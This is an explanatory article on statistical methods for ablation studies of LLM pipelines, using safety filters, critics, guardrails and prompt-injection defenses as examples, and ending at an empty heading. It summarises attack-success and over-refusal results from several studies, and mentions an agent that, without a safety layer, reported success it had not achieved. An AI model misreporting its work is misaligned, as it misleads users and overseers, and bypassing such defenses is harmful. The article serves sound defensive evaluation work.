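# Statistical rigor in ablation studies of LLM pipelines and safety components

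## What an ablation study of an LLM pipeline is

An ablation study is an experiment in which researchers remove one part of a system and measure how the system's results change. A typical product built on a large language model (LLM) is a pipeline, which combines one or more calls to a model with other parts such as document retrieval, filters and reviewers. Each part that a developer can switch off or replace is a component, and each one adds expense or delay, or makes the product less useful. To find out whether a component is worth keeping, the developer runs the pipeline with and without it and compares the scores.

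### A customer-service agent and its ablation table

An online shop might use a customer-service agent that answers questions, looks up accounts and issues refunds. An input filter, a small classifier, reads each customer's message and blocks it if it looks like an attempt to manipulate the agent. The main model then drafts a reply or an action, such as a refund. A critic stage, which is a second model call, compares the draft with the shop's policy and returns it for revision if something is wrong. Finally, an output filter scans the final text for anything the shop must not reveal, such as another customer's address. Both filters are safety filters, meaning components that inspect inputs, outputs or actions and block those they class as harmful.

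To test the components, the developers collect 200 attacks, such as messages that try to get a refund for an order nobody placed, and 200 harmless requests. They send all 400 through five versions of the pipeline, called arms. For each arm, they record the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and over-refusal, which is when the pipeline blocks or refuses harmless requests. The numbers here are invented, but the layout is common.

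| Arm | Attacks that succeeded (of 200) | Harmless requests refused (of 200) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full pipeline | 12 (6%) | 14 (7%) |
| Without input filter | 30 (15%) | 6 (3%) |
| Without critic stage | 18 (9%) | 13 (6.5%) |
| Without output filter | 12 (6%) | 12 (6%) |
| Main model alone | 76 (38%) | 3 (1.5%) |

To interpret each row, developers can use two questions that Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends from laboratory journal clubs: what did the experimenters measure, and what claims does the measurement support? *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of claim that people often conflate. For the critic's row, the descriptive claim is that 18 attacks succeeded without the critic and 12 with it, which is indisputable. The inferential claim is that the critic lowers the success rate for attacks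 of this kind in general, including those the developers never collected. The evaluative claim is that the critic makes the agent safer, which also requires an argument that this success rate captures what the shop means by safety. The paper gives the analogy of a drug trial in which 65% of treated patients survive three years, compared with 40% of the others. Even if the difference is real, whether the drug is superior also depends on its side effects and perhaps its price.

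With the input filter and the critic in place, removing the output filter did not change how many of these 200 attacks succeeded. This does not show that the output filter does nothing, because the components seem to overlap. Removing all three lets 64 more attacks succeed (last row), while the three single removals add up to only 24.

Every row also depends on the mix of attacks the developers collected. *MAS-Guard* (2026), an evaluation of a safety system for groups of agents, reports attack success rates for individual components on a benchmark called ASB. The rate was 15.0% with only the component that inspects each input, tool call and tool result, and 36.6% with only the component that checks behavior against broad task and role policies. On the fake-completion subset, the rates were 17.0% and 63.2%.

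### Why both outcomes belong in the table

A filter that blocks every message has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Removing the filter lowers over-refusal to the main model's own rate. Most filters score each message and block those above a cutoff. Developers choose the cutoff, so they can make either rate look good by making the other worse.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) compares a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with and without a guardrail in front of it. The guardrail, Jev, is a model that returns a probability instead of text. Of 720 prompts that benchmarks label harmful, Qwen alone answered 527. When Jev blocked every prompt with a harmfulness score of 0.5 or more, the pipeline answered 17. But refusals rose from 3 to 27 on 250 harmless prompts from a benchmark designed to catch exaggerated caution.

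In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's second, gentler design, Jev blocked a prompt outright only if it scored 0.9 or above. For scores between 0.3 and 0.9, it reviewed the model's answer before release. They then ablated the review, reconstructing the arm without it from stored responses. The review blocked 13 responses, seven to harmful prompts and six to harmless ones. This reduced the number of harmful prompts answered from 47 to 40, but raised the number of harmless prompts refused from 4 to 10. A vendor could truthfully advertise the review as cutting harmful answers by 15%, and a customer couldn't tell from that figure that it also refused more harmless prompts.

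The same trade-off appears in deployed systems. In Claude Code, a coding agent, a classifier checks risky actions such as shell commands before the agent carries them out. Its first stage is quick, and its second reasons at length about whatever the first flagged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports results for the first stage alone and for both stages together. Adding the second stage cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4% in a test on 10,000 real actions, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases. Anthropic calls the two-stage classifier a substantial improvement for users who had switched off all permission prompts and "arguably a regression" for those who had carefully checked every action. The classifier now runs by default on several subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now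 the default in Claude Code*.

Readers need to know both how often a system refuses harmless prompts and how often it complies with harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, the model Airavata refused 40.70% of harmless prompts and still produced unsafe content for 11.70% of toxic ones, while the rates for Qwen-2.5-7B were 0.80% and 0.16%. These are differences between models with different training. Readers also need both rates for a single filter, even though its cutoff ties them together.

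### Where the method came from

Biologists studied systems by removing parts long before engineers did. In the nineteenth century, the French physiologist Pierre Flourens cut away parts of animals' nervous systems and observed which abilities the animals lost. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, brought the word "ablation" into the field in a 1975 tutorial on speech-understanding systems. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken et al., 2025) recounts Newell's point that engineers often do not know what each part of a system contributes, even when they designed all of it. The method requires that the system still run without the part, even if less well. Developers would learn nothing from deleting a pipeline's main model, so they can only replace it with a weaker one.

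Neural-network researchers later adopted the practice on a large scale and broadened the term. Hütten and colleagues note that it now covers tuning settings and replacing modules as well as removing components, and that researchers often run these experiments to justify a design choice after the fact. So the person running the ablation has often built the component being tested and hopes it works.

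Another line of research uses ablation in a sense closer to the surgical one. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, then disabled single units by setting their incoming weights to zero. Disabling one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while disabling another lowered it by 1.4. Researchers who study the internals of language models similarly replace activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists the usual substitutes: zeros, averages, added noise, or values from a different input. These researchers want to know how a trained network represents and uses what it has learned. The shop's developers leave the inside of every model alone and want to know whether a whole component is worth having, which is the only question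 that matters for the table.

Early advocates of ablation saw little need for statistics. In *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*, Langley (1988) recommended "lesions", which meant running a learning system with and without a component. Langley wrote that an experimenter with complete control over the algorithm and the environment has "no need for repeated observations or statistical tests", but allowed for rare exceptions.

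An LLM pipeline is one of the exceptions. The model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same message can get two different replies, and the 200 attacks are a small sample of those that customers might send. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models, describes the result of any such test as "a noisy estimate of an underlying population quantity". *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a statistics guide for people who test language models, observed that most question-and-answer tests still lacked error bars.

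### Standard error, confidence interval, p-value and power

The critic's row alone illustrates all four terms. The critic's apparent effect is a 3-percentage-point drop in the attack success rate, from 9% to 6%.

The standard error measures how far an estimate would typically stray from the true value if the developers repeated the study with fresh attacks. For a rate p measured on n items it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With the critic that gives √(0.06 × 0.94 / 200) = 0.017, or 1.7 points, and without it 2.0 points. For the difference between the two rates, the squares add: √(1.7² + 2.0²) ≈ 2.6 points. The noise is nearly as large as the effect. (This treats the arms as if each had its own 200 attacks. Both in fact faced the same ones, and an analysis that uses the pairing is often more precise.)

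A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Here that is 3 ± 5.2, or −2.2 to 8.2 points, so the data are compatible both with a critic that stops a good share of the attacks and with one that makes matters slightly worse. Over many repeated studies, 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true value. The 95% is not the probability that this particular interval contains it. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of how people read statistics, found that many people overstate that certainty. It also found that people who see intervals make fewer flat statements that an effect exists or doesn't.

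*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that attacks on an undefended model succeeded at a rate of 0.74 over 300 attempts, with an interval of 0.69 to 0.79, which the formula above reproduces. Adding a guard model, a separate model that screens for harm, reduced the rate to 0.03. With five of the six other safeguards, the rate stayed within the undefended model's interval. This is little evidence that those five work, but it doesn't prove them useless, because a safeguard that truly cut the rate to 0.70 would look the same.

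The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the component had no effect. The critic's 3-point difference is 1.14 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.25. A critic with no effect would produce a difference at least this large in about one study in four. The input filter's difference is 9 points, with a standard error of 3.0 and a p-value of about 0.003. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so the input filter's result is significant and the critic's is not. A p-value of 0.25 does not mean that the critic has a 25% chance of being useless. Such misreadings are common, and *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) provides a guide to them.

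Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose the critic truly lowers the rate from 9% to 6%. To be significant, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.2 points. With 200 attacks per arm, that happens only about one time in five, and the other four times the developers would report no significant effect even though the critic works. Raising the power to 80% would take roughly 1,200 attacks per arm.

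### How a row of the table can mislead

Someone who reads "Without critic stage: 18" can go wrong in at least eight ways.

1. The six extra attacks are the critic's effect with both filters running. With the input filter gone, the same critic might stop thirty.
2. A second run on the same attacks could turn 18 into 15, and a fresh set of attacks could move the count further.
3. The developers wrote one prompt for the critic and fixed one set of model settings. Another wording might give a different effect, or none.
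4. Somebody had to decide which attacks succeeded. Usually that is another model, a judge, and its mistakes may fall more heavily on one arm than on the other.
5. Two hundred attacks reveal little about a failure that happens once in a thousand conversations, and a count of zero would not mean a rate of zero.
6. Four reduced arms and two outcomes make eight comparisons with the full pipeline. Luck alone can make one of them look significant, and the developers choose which ones to publish.
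7. The critic adds a model call to every reply. The same money, spent on a larger main model or on several drafts, might buy as much safety.
8. The 200 attacks stay fixed, while a real attacker who fails will try something else.

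## What removing one component measures

When the shop's developers switch off the critic and count 18 successful attacks instead of 12, they are estimating a quantity with an exact definition. Let S be the set of other components that are running. Let v(S) be the pipeline's expected score, which is its average over all the items it might face and all the runs it might make on them. The component effect of part i is then

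v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

or the expected score with i added to S, minus the expected score of S alone. For safety components, the share of attacks stopped is a convenient score, because a useful component then has a positive effect.

The formula contains S because a component's effect is defined relative to the rest of the pipeline. The shop's critic has four effects, one for each combination of filters that could be running with it, and the ablation table estimates only one of them. In a pipeline of k components, each component has 2^(k−1) effects, which can differ greatly.

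Developers also have to decide what the system without the component should include. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a defense for tool-using agents and gave the undefended agent the same software wrapper as the defended ones, so that the wrapper's effect would not be attributed to the defense. When the removed component is a critic, a fair control may also have to use the saved model call for something else.

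### Four designs

| Design | Arms for k components | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | k + 1 | What does the full pipeline lose if the developers switch this part off? |
| Add-one-in | k + 1 | What does this part add to the bare pipeline, or to the parts already added? |
| Replacement | k + 1 | Is this part better than a simpler one doing the same job? |
| Full factorial | 2^k | How does each part's effect depend on which others are running? |

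Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, notes that most papers use leave-one-out or add-one-in. He considers replacement the most rigorous of the three designs that need relatively few runs when a component has a natural simpler counterpart. None of the three can show how two components depend on each other, so an experimenter who changes one condition at a time won't discover that a method helps only when two conditions hold together.

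Add-one-in has a further weakness when developers add components cumulatively, because each component's measured gain depends on the order. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of research tasks for AI agents, includes a typical draft table. The baseline scores 61.2, adding module A gives 66.2, adding B gives 67.2 and adding C gives 67.7. The table is meant to show that A provides the largest gain, but it has no arm with only B or only C, and either might have gained five points if added first.

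*NetAgent* (2026) tests an agent that analyzes network traffic by replacing some components and removing others. Replacing its three-tier memory with plain notes lowered F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms, by 35.57 points. Replacing the model that writes and runs its code with a much smaller one lowered F1 by only 0.06 points because other components caught the extra errors, although the smaller model wrote 4.9 times as much code. The effect of removing the agent's knowledge base depended heavily on which other components were present. F1 fell by 5.39 points when the agent still had its classifier tools and by 68.94 points in a setting without them.

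### Two filters that each stop 80%

Suppose every harmful attempt succeeds against an unprotected pipeline, and each of two filters alone stops 80% of them. The share they stop together depends on whether they miss the same attempts.

| | Filters catch independently | Filters catch the same attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gets through with neither | 100% | 100% |
| Gets through with one | 20% | 20% |
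| Gets through with both | 4% | 20% |
| Leave-one-out effect of each | 16 points | 0 points |
| Shapley value of each | 48 points | 40 points |

If two filters each miss 20% of attempts and their misses are independent, 4% of attempts get past both. Removing either filter raises that rate to 20%. If the filters catch the same attempts, 20% get through with either filter or both, so leave-one-out ablation makes each look useless. A developer who removed both filters because of those results would let every attempt through.

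The interaction measures this dependence. For parts i and j, with the other components S held fixed, it is

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

which is the effect of i when j is running, minus the effect of i when j is not. With the share of attempts stopped as the score, identical filters give 80 − 80 − 80 + 0 = −80 points. A negative interaction means that the parts overlap, and a positive one means that each works better with the other.

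Two independent filters that each stop 80% of what reaches them stop 96% together. On an additive scale, they also have a negative interaction, 96 − 80 − 80 + 0 = −64 points, because the second filter can only stop what the first lets through. They have no interaction on a ratio scale, because each filter passes a fifth of what reaches it whether or not the other is running. So a claim that two safeguards interact means little without the scale used to measure the interaction.

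The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a joint payoff, compresses all of a part's effects into one average. Imagine adding the k components in every possible order and recording how much the score changes when i arrives. The average change is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that lacks i, |S| is the number of parts in S, and the weight is the share of orders in which exactly those parts come before i. For two identical filters, each stops 80 points if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so each gets 40. The values always add up to the gap between the full pipeline and the bare one.

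The Shapley value is therefore a reasonable way to divide credit for the total improvement among components, but a poor guide to which one to switch off. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components, including tool use, planning and reflection. On 100 math word problems, the full agent scored 0.240, and the same agent without planning scored 0.420. Planning's leave-one-out effect was therefore −0.18, which is the relevant figure for someone running the full agent. Its Shapley value was only −0.057, because that average includes smaller agents that planning harmed less or even helped.

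Real filters probably fall between the two columns of the table. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), which studies checks on agents' actions, draws on a result by Eckhardt and Lee that separately built checks fail together just because some cases are harder than others. Suppose half the attempts are easy and both filters catch all of them, while each filter independently misses 40% of the hard half. Each filter still misses 20% overall, but both miss 16% of the hard half, so 8% of all attempts get through. That is twice the 4% expected if the filters' misses were independent across all attempts.

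*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) warns that guardrail models from different developers may share training data, design choices or evaluation methods, and so fail on the same inputs.

### Two defenses tested in all eight combinations

Li and colleagues ran the full factorial on the three parts of PACE. Path confinement blocks a tool call when untrusted or secret data could flow into a harmful effect. Effect verification checks whether the user's request authorizes what the call would do, and it can restore calls that path confinement blocked. Boundary adaptation adjusts what happens at the point of execution. All eight arms faced the same 1,167 cases from eight benchmarks, with the same model and judge. Three of the benchmarks show most of the pattern (all figures are percentages):

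| Parts running | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | PASB: attacks succeeded | MCPTox: refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.4 | 76.8 | 41.4 | 42.2 |
| Path confinement | 0.0 | 13.6 | 31.0 | 78.4 |
| Effect verification | 0.0 | 64.6 | 0.0 | 99.3 |
| Boundary adaptation | 33.3 | 76.8 | 41.4 | 0.8 |
| Path + effect | 0.0 | 65.2 | 0.0 | 98.5 |
| Path + boundary | 0.0 | 13.6 | 39.7 | 46.5 |
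| Effect + boundary | 0.0 | 66.2 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| All three | 0.0 | 67.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 |

On AgentDojo, the full defense cuts attack success from 37.4% to 0%, and removing any one of its three parts leaves it at 0%. A leave-one-out study would therefore have made all three parts look useless. The factorial experiment shows that this happens because path confinement and effect verification are each enough on their own.

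They are not equally good, though. Path confinement alone stops the attacks by blocking so much that the agent completes only 13.6% of its tasks, compared with 76.8% when neither component is on. When effect verification is already on, adding path confinement barely changes task completion (64.6% without it, 65.2% with it). With boundary adaptation off, the interaction is 65.2 − 13.6 − 64.6 + 76.8 = 63.8 percentage points, toward higher task completion.

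On each of the other two benchmarks, one component stands out. On PASB, removing effect verification from the full defense raises attack success from 0% to 39.7%. On MCPTox, removing boundary adaptation raises refusals from 2.3% to 98.5%.

Li and colleagues conclude that effect verification provides most of the security and that boundary adaptation keeps the agent from refusing everything. The table supports both conclusions, at least for this model and these cases. The evidence for keeping path confinement is much weaker. With the other two parts running, it lowered attack success only on the WASP benchmark, from 8.3% to zero in one attack format and from 16.7% to zero in the other. Li and colleagues say the full combination has "no demonstrated unique security benefit". They ran each arm once under a single seed and claim no statistical significance. They also switched the four mechanisms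 that make up effect verification on and off together, so the experiment can't show which of the four are responsible for its effect.

*MAS-Guard* also reports all eight combinations of its three parts: an agent-level guard on inputs and tool use, semantic checks against role policies, and deterministic checks, which apply fixed rules about who may send what to whom. Across six benchmarks, attack success was 27.1% with none of the parts and 26.4% with deterministic checks alone (both ±1.1 points). It was 7.8% (±0.7) with the agent-level guard alone and 5.1% (±0.6) with semantic checks added to that guard.

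The 2.7-point gain from the semantic checks is well outside the noise, and the checks helped most where one would expect. Attack success fell from 23.8% to 12.0% on a benchmark in which malicious instructions spread from agent to agent, but only from 15.0% to 14.2% on the single-agent benchmark ASB. In one recorded case, the semantic checks blocked a request that the agent-level guard had let through, which turned a quiz for one student into access to every student's records.

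The two also complement each other better than independent filters would. Semantic checks alone left about four fifths of the original attacks successful, so if the two worked independently, the attack success rate with both would be about 6.2% (0.8 × 7.8%). The observed rate was 5.1%.

The factorial gives more convincing evidence than a single row could that the deterministic checks had little effect. They changed overall attack success by less than a point whether they ran alone, with the agent-level guard, with the semantic checks or with both. When added to both, they changed it by 0.3 points. The margin of error is about 0.8 points if the arms are treated as separate samples, so a benefit much above one point looks unlikely. The result may not extend to other attacks, because rules about routes and message formats can only stop attacks that break them, and these benchmarks may contain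 few that do.

The overall rates also depend on how many cases each benchmark contributes. OverThink, which counts an attack as successful if it makes the model waste reasoning tokens, supplies 35% of the adversarial cases. The agent-level guard cut the attack success rate on OverThink from 34.5% to zero, which accounts for about 12 points of its 19-point reduction in the overall rate. The separate benchmark results are more informative for a developer who worries more about leaked records than slow answers. The ablation table also has no column for harmless tasks, so readers cannot tell from it how much each part reduces usefulness.

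### Floors and ceilings

Two of PACE's benchmark rows, ASB and InjecAgent-Enhanced, are zero in all eight arms, including the undefended one. Li and colleagues note that such rows "identify no layer". No component can improve on zero (a floor effect), so these rows can't show whether a component works.

The floor here came from the selection of cases. None of the ASB attacks in the ablation succeeded, but on the full ASB benchmark, the most effective type of attack succeeded against the same undefended model 88.5% of the time. A developer who looked only at the ablation could conclude that the model was robust when the cases were just easy to resist.

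Other components can also limit how far performance falls when one is removed. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) tested a safety layer between a model and a company's business software. When the layer's protections were switched off, the software's own permission checks still caught most of the violations. Only two harmful actions got through in 25 trials, both of them valid changes to the wrong record. Switching off the same protections would have had a larger effect if the software's checks had been weaker.

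Ceilings can also hide a component's effect on scores that should go up. *AURA* (2026) describes an agent that tries to infer what its user needs. Removing its components one at a time had no measurable effect on a workload of routine days, because ordinary actions such as sleeping at home at 6 a.m. pass any reasonable check, and any remaining differences were smaller than the judge's noise of about ±0.03. On questions that required facts about the user's surroundings, the same system raised the score from 0.07 to 0.64.

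*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that its add-ons for a coding agent helped more on harder tasks. They raised the score by at most 0.011 on easier tasks, where the plain agent already scored 0.910, but from 0.720 to 0.789 on ten harder ones. Most of the gain on the harder tasks came from two on which the plain agent sometimes failed completely.

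Developers should check the bare pipeline's score before running the ablation. If attacks almost never succeed against it, the developers need harder attacks. If attacks succeed against the bare pipeline but not the full one, the developers should test each component by adding it alone to the bare pipeline as well as by removing it from the full one.

### Components tuned to work together

Developers usually tune a pipeline with all its parts in place. They might set the shop's input filter to a lenient cutoff because the critic catches what the filter misses. Removing the critic then leaves the filter at a cutoff nobody would have chosen without a critic, so the ablation overstates how much the shop needs one. Path confinement in PACE is an extreme case, since it blocks so many calls that the agent is nearly useless unless effect verification restores the legitimate ones.

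An operator deciding whether to switch off a component should measure the effect of removing it with everything else unchanged, because that is what will happen in production. A designer deciding whether to build the component should compare the best pipeline with it against the best pipeline without it. This requires tuning both pipelines with equal effort, on items kept out of the final test. Most published ablations make the first comparison, but readers tend to interpret the results as if they came from the second.

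Removing a component can also remove a benefit that nobody meant to test. Sohail and Haider's system completed 23 of 25 tasks with its safety layer and only 17 without it. The model had been using the layer's error messages to fix its mistakes, and without them it retried blindly or reported success it had not achieved. An operator who removed the layer would lose those six tasks, but the comparison does not show that blocking makes an agent more capable, because a pipeline with good error messages and no blocking might have done as well.

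### The cost of a factorial

Full factorial designs can become expensive as components are added. Three components need 8 arms, five need 32 and ten need 1,024, and each arm of an agent benchmark can cost a lot to run. More arms also mean more comparisons to correct for.

The objection is weak for small pipelines. The shop has already run five of its eight arms, and running the other three, each with a single component on, would take 1,200 more requests. Every arm would also contribute to every estimate. The critic's average effect would be based on 800 attack runs with the critic and 800 without it, compared with 200 of each in the leave-one-out row, although the extra runs would repeat the same 200 attacks.

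For larger pipelines, a fractional factorial design runs a chosen subset of the possible combinations. Ho and colleagues tested four add-ons: document search, a memory sheet, a validator the agent could call, and a validator that ran whenever the agent tried to finish. They ran the 8 of 16 combinations that had an even number of add-ons, so that no add-on's average effect could be confused with an interaction between two others. Document search lowered the score by 0.037 on the easier tasks, the largest effect of the four.

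However, this reduced design confounds the two-way interactions in pairs. It cannot separate the interaction between the two validators from the one between document search and the memory sheet. This is a problem here because both validators run the same check and are the add-ons most likely to overlap.

Developers can instead test only the interactions that are likely to matter. These include interactions between parts that screen for the same attacks, such as two filters, and between parts that act on each other's output, such as a blocker and a component that restores blocked calls. Each pair needs four arms (both parts on, only the first on, only the second on, and both off), with everything else left running.

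Even then, an interaction takes more attacks to measure precisely than a component's average effect. If the four arms have equal numbers of independent attacks and similar noise, the interaction's standard error is twice as large, so the same precision takes four times as many attacks.

### When models design the ablation

Researchers have begun asking language models to plan these experiments. *ABGEN* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models the background, method and main results of a language-processing paper and asked them to design an ablation of one named component. Expert reviewers rated the best model's designs 4.11 out of 5 on average, against 4.80 for designs by human experts. An automated judge barely distinguished the models, giving all 18 overall scores between 4.65 and 4.96, while the experts' averages ranged from 3.28 to 4.11.

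*AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) sets models a harder task, deciding which parts to test. The model either reads a paper up to the end of its method section and proposes ablations, or reads a full submission and proposes the missing ones. The best model, GPT-5.4, found 45% of the ablations that the authors had run or the reviewers had requested. Ten doctoral students each tried the first task on one paper. They scored 0.66 on a measure that penalizes both missed and superfluous ablations, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.43. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.4 with stronger models, so the gap may have narrowed. The models were much better at proposing to remove a component than at proposing a sensible substitute, and the modifications they suggested often only changed the value of a setting.

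## Chance variation between runs and between test items

The shop's developers had only 200 attacks and ran each one once per arm. Without the critic, 18 attacks succeeded. That count could have been different because the same attack can succeed in one run and fail in the next (run-to-run noise), or because another 200 attacks might have been easier or harder to resist (item noise). Repeating the runs reduces only run-to-run noise. To reduce item noise, the developers need more attacks or a comparison that cancels it.

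### Why the same input gives different outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software usually draws one at random. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favors more likely tokens. At temperature zero the software picks the most likely token, so in theory the same input always gives the same output.

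Even when a model always picks the most likely token, the same prompt often produces different outputs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the output then builds on a different token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation to server load. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, whose size changes with traffic, and the order of the additions depends on that size.

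A large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when asked to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the software added numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout.

Hardware can also change a model's accuracy. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition math problems, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups with a common 16-bit number format, and zero with 32-bit numbers. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the 16-bit standard deviation was only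 1.04 points, partly because chance differences average out over more problems.

Developers who run their own models can make outputs exactly repeatable, but the models run more slowly. Thinking Machines Lab's version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of about 34% for a later version. Customers of a hosted model have less control, because the provider can change the hardware, the software or the load at any time.

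### Agents turn small differences into large ones

An agent acts on its own earlier output, so a one-word difference can change its later actions. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 coding-agent configurations on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified, repeating each configuration ten times with the same setup. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs, depending on the configuration.

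In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. One run then searched for a class in a particular file, and its patch broke the code. The other searched the whole directory, found the right place and fixed the bug.

Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread between runs in this experiment, and it changed the solve rate. The agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. A developer who tests at zero to get less noisy results and then deploys at 1.0 has not measured the performance of the deployed pipeline.

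Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, removed item noise by using a single task, which was to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. The typical standard deviation between identical runs (0.0107 on their accuracy measure) was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages (0.0095). When they compared two pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that detecting the differences they observed between agents would take 39 to 113 runs per arm. These figures are for one task, but an ablation of a coding agent could easily have the same problem.

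An agent's score also depends on its computing resources and the version of the tasks. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with six different resource allowances. Scores under the most and least generous allowances differed by 6 points, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). Terminal-Bench (2026) had to fix 28 of the 89 tasks, and the score of one agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, then rose by 12.1%. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* attributes the problems partly to changes in outside software since the benchmark's release and to time or memory limits that were too tight for valid solutions.

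These differences are systematic, so more runs will not average them out. If the shop tests the full pipeline on Monday and the arm without the critic on Friday, a change at the model provider on Wednesday will look like an effect of the critic. The developers should alternate the arms on the same machines over the same period. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had every machine run every pairing for this reason, although in a later comparison all the runs of a larger model came a day after those of the smaller one.

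### Splitting the variance

Let A be the score of one arm on a randomly chosen item in one run, μ its overall average, and m(x) its average over many runs on item x. Then

A − μ = [A − m(x)] + [m(x) − μ]

Square both sides and average over runs and items. The cross term disappears, because for any fixed item A − m(x) averages to zero. What remains is the law of total variance:

Var(A) = Var[m(x)] + E[Var(A | x)]

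or total variance = item variance + run-to-run variance. The item variance measures how much the average score differs from item to item, and the run-to-run variance is the spread between runs on a single item, averaged over the items.

If developers run N items K times each, the standard error of the arm's average score is

√[ (item variance + run-to-run variance / K) / N ]

More runs therefore shrink only the second term, while more items shrink both. For example, the shop's 9% attack success rate without the critic could have two extreme explanations. The same 18 attacks might succeed every time while the other 182 never do, or each of the 200 attacks might succeed 9% of the time.

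| Test | Standard error if the same 18 always succeed | Standard error if each succeeds 9% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 attacks, 1 run each | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 200 attacks, 5 runs each | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 200 attacks, 100 runs each | 2.0 points | 0.2 points |
| 1,000 attacks, 1 run each | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |

A single run of the 200 attacks cannot distinguish the two cases. For the same number of requests, new attacks are always at least as informative as repeats. However, somebody has to write new attacks, while repeats need only computing time.

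### Comparing two arms on the same items

The developers mainly want to know the difference between arms A and B, and its variance is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the two arms tend to succeed and fail on the same items. It would be zero if each arm were tested on its own set of attacks. A paired comparison analyzes the differences item by item, and so subtracts the covariance.

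Ablation arms gain a lot from this because they are nearly the same system. The shop's arms share a main model, its instructions and both filters, so an attack that fools one arm will usually fool the other. How much the shop gains depends on how far the 18 attacks that succeeded without the critic overlap with the 12 that succeeded with it:

| Succeeded in both arms | Only without critic | Only with critic | Standard error of the 3-point difference |
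| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 6 | 0 | 1.2 points |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 1.9 points |
| 1 | 17 | 11 | 2.6 points |

The overlap in the bottom row is about what chance would give, and the standard error there matches the unpaired one. In the top row, the 95% interval for the critic's effect is 0.6 to 5.4 points, which excludes zero. An exact test is safer with so few disagreements, and it gives p = 0.03. The ablation table reports only the totals, 18 and 12, so a reader can't tell which row applies. Developers should publish the result for each item.

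Pairing does not remove run-to-run noise. When the arms run separately, their random draws on a given item are independent, and the variance of the difference becomes

Var(A − B) = Var[m_A(x) − m_B(x)] + E[Var(A | x) + Var(B | x)]

The first term is now the variation in the component's effect from item to item. It is zero if the critic lowers every attack's chance of success by the same amount, and large if the critic always stops one kind of attack but never the others. The second term includes the full run-to-run variance of both arms.

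Developers can sometimes also cancel part of the run-to-run noise by feeding the same stored draft to both arms, as Cognetti and Krishnamachari did when they reconstructed the arm without their review step from saved responses. This works well for a filter or critic that acts on a finished answer, but less well for an agent, because the two arms face different situations once the critic has changed one action.

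### Wang's measurements

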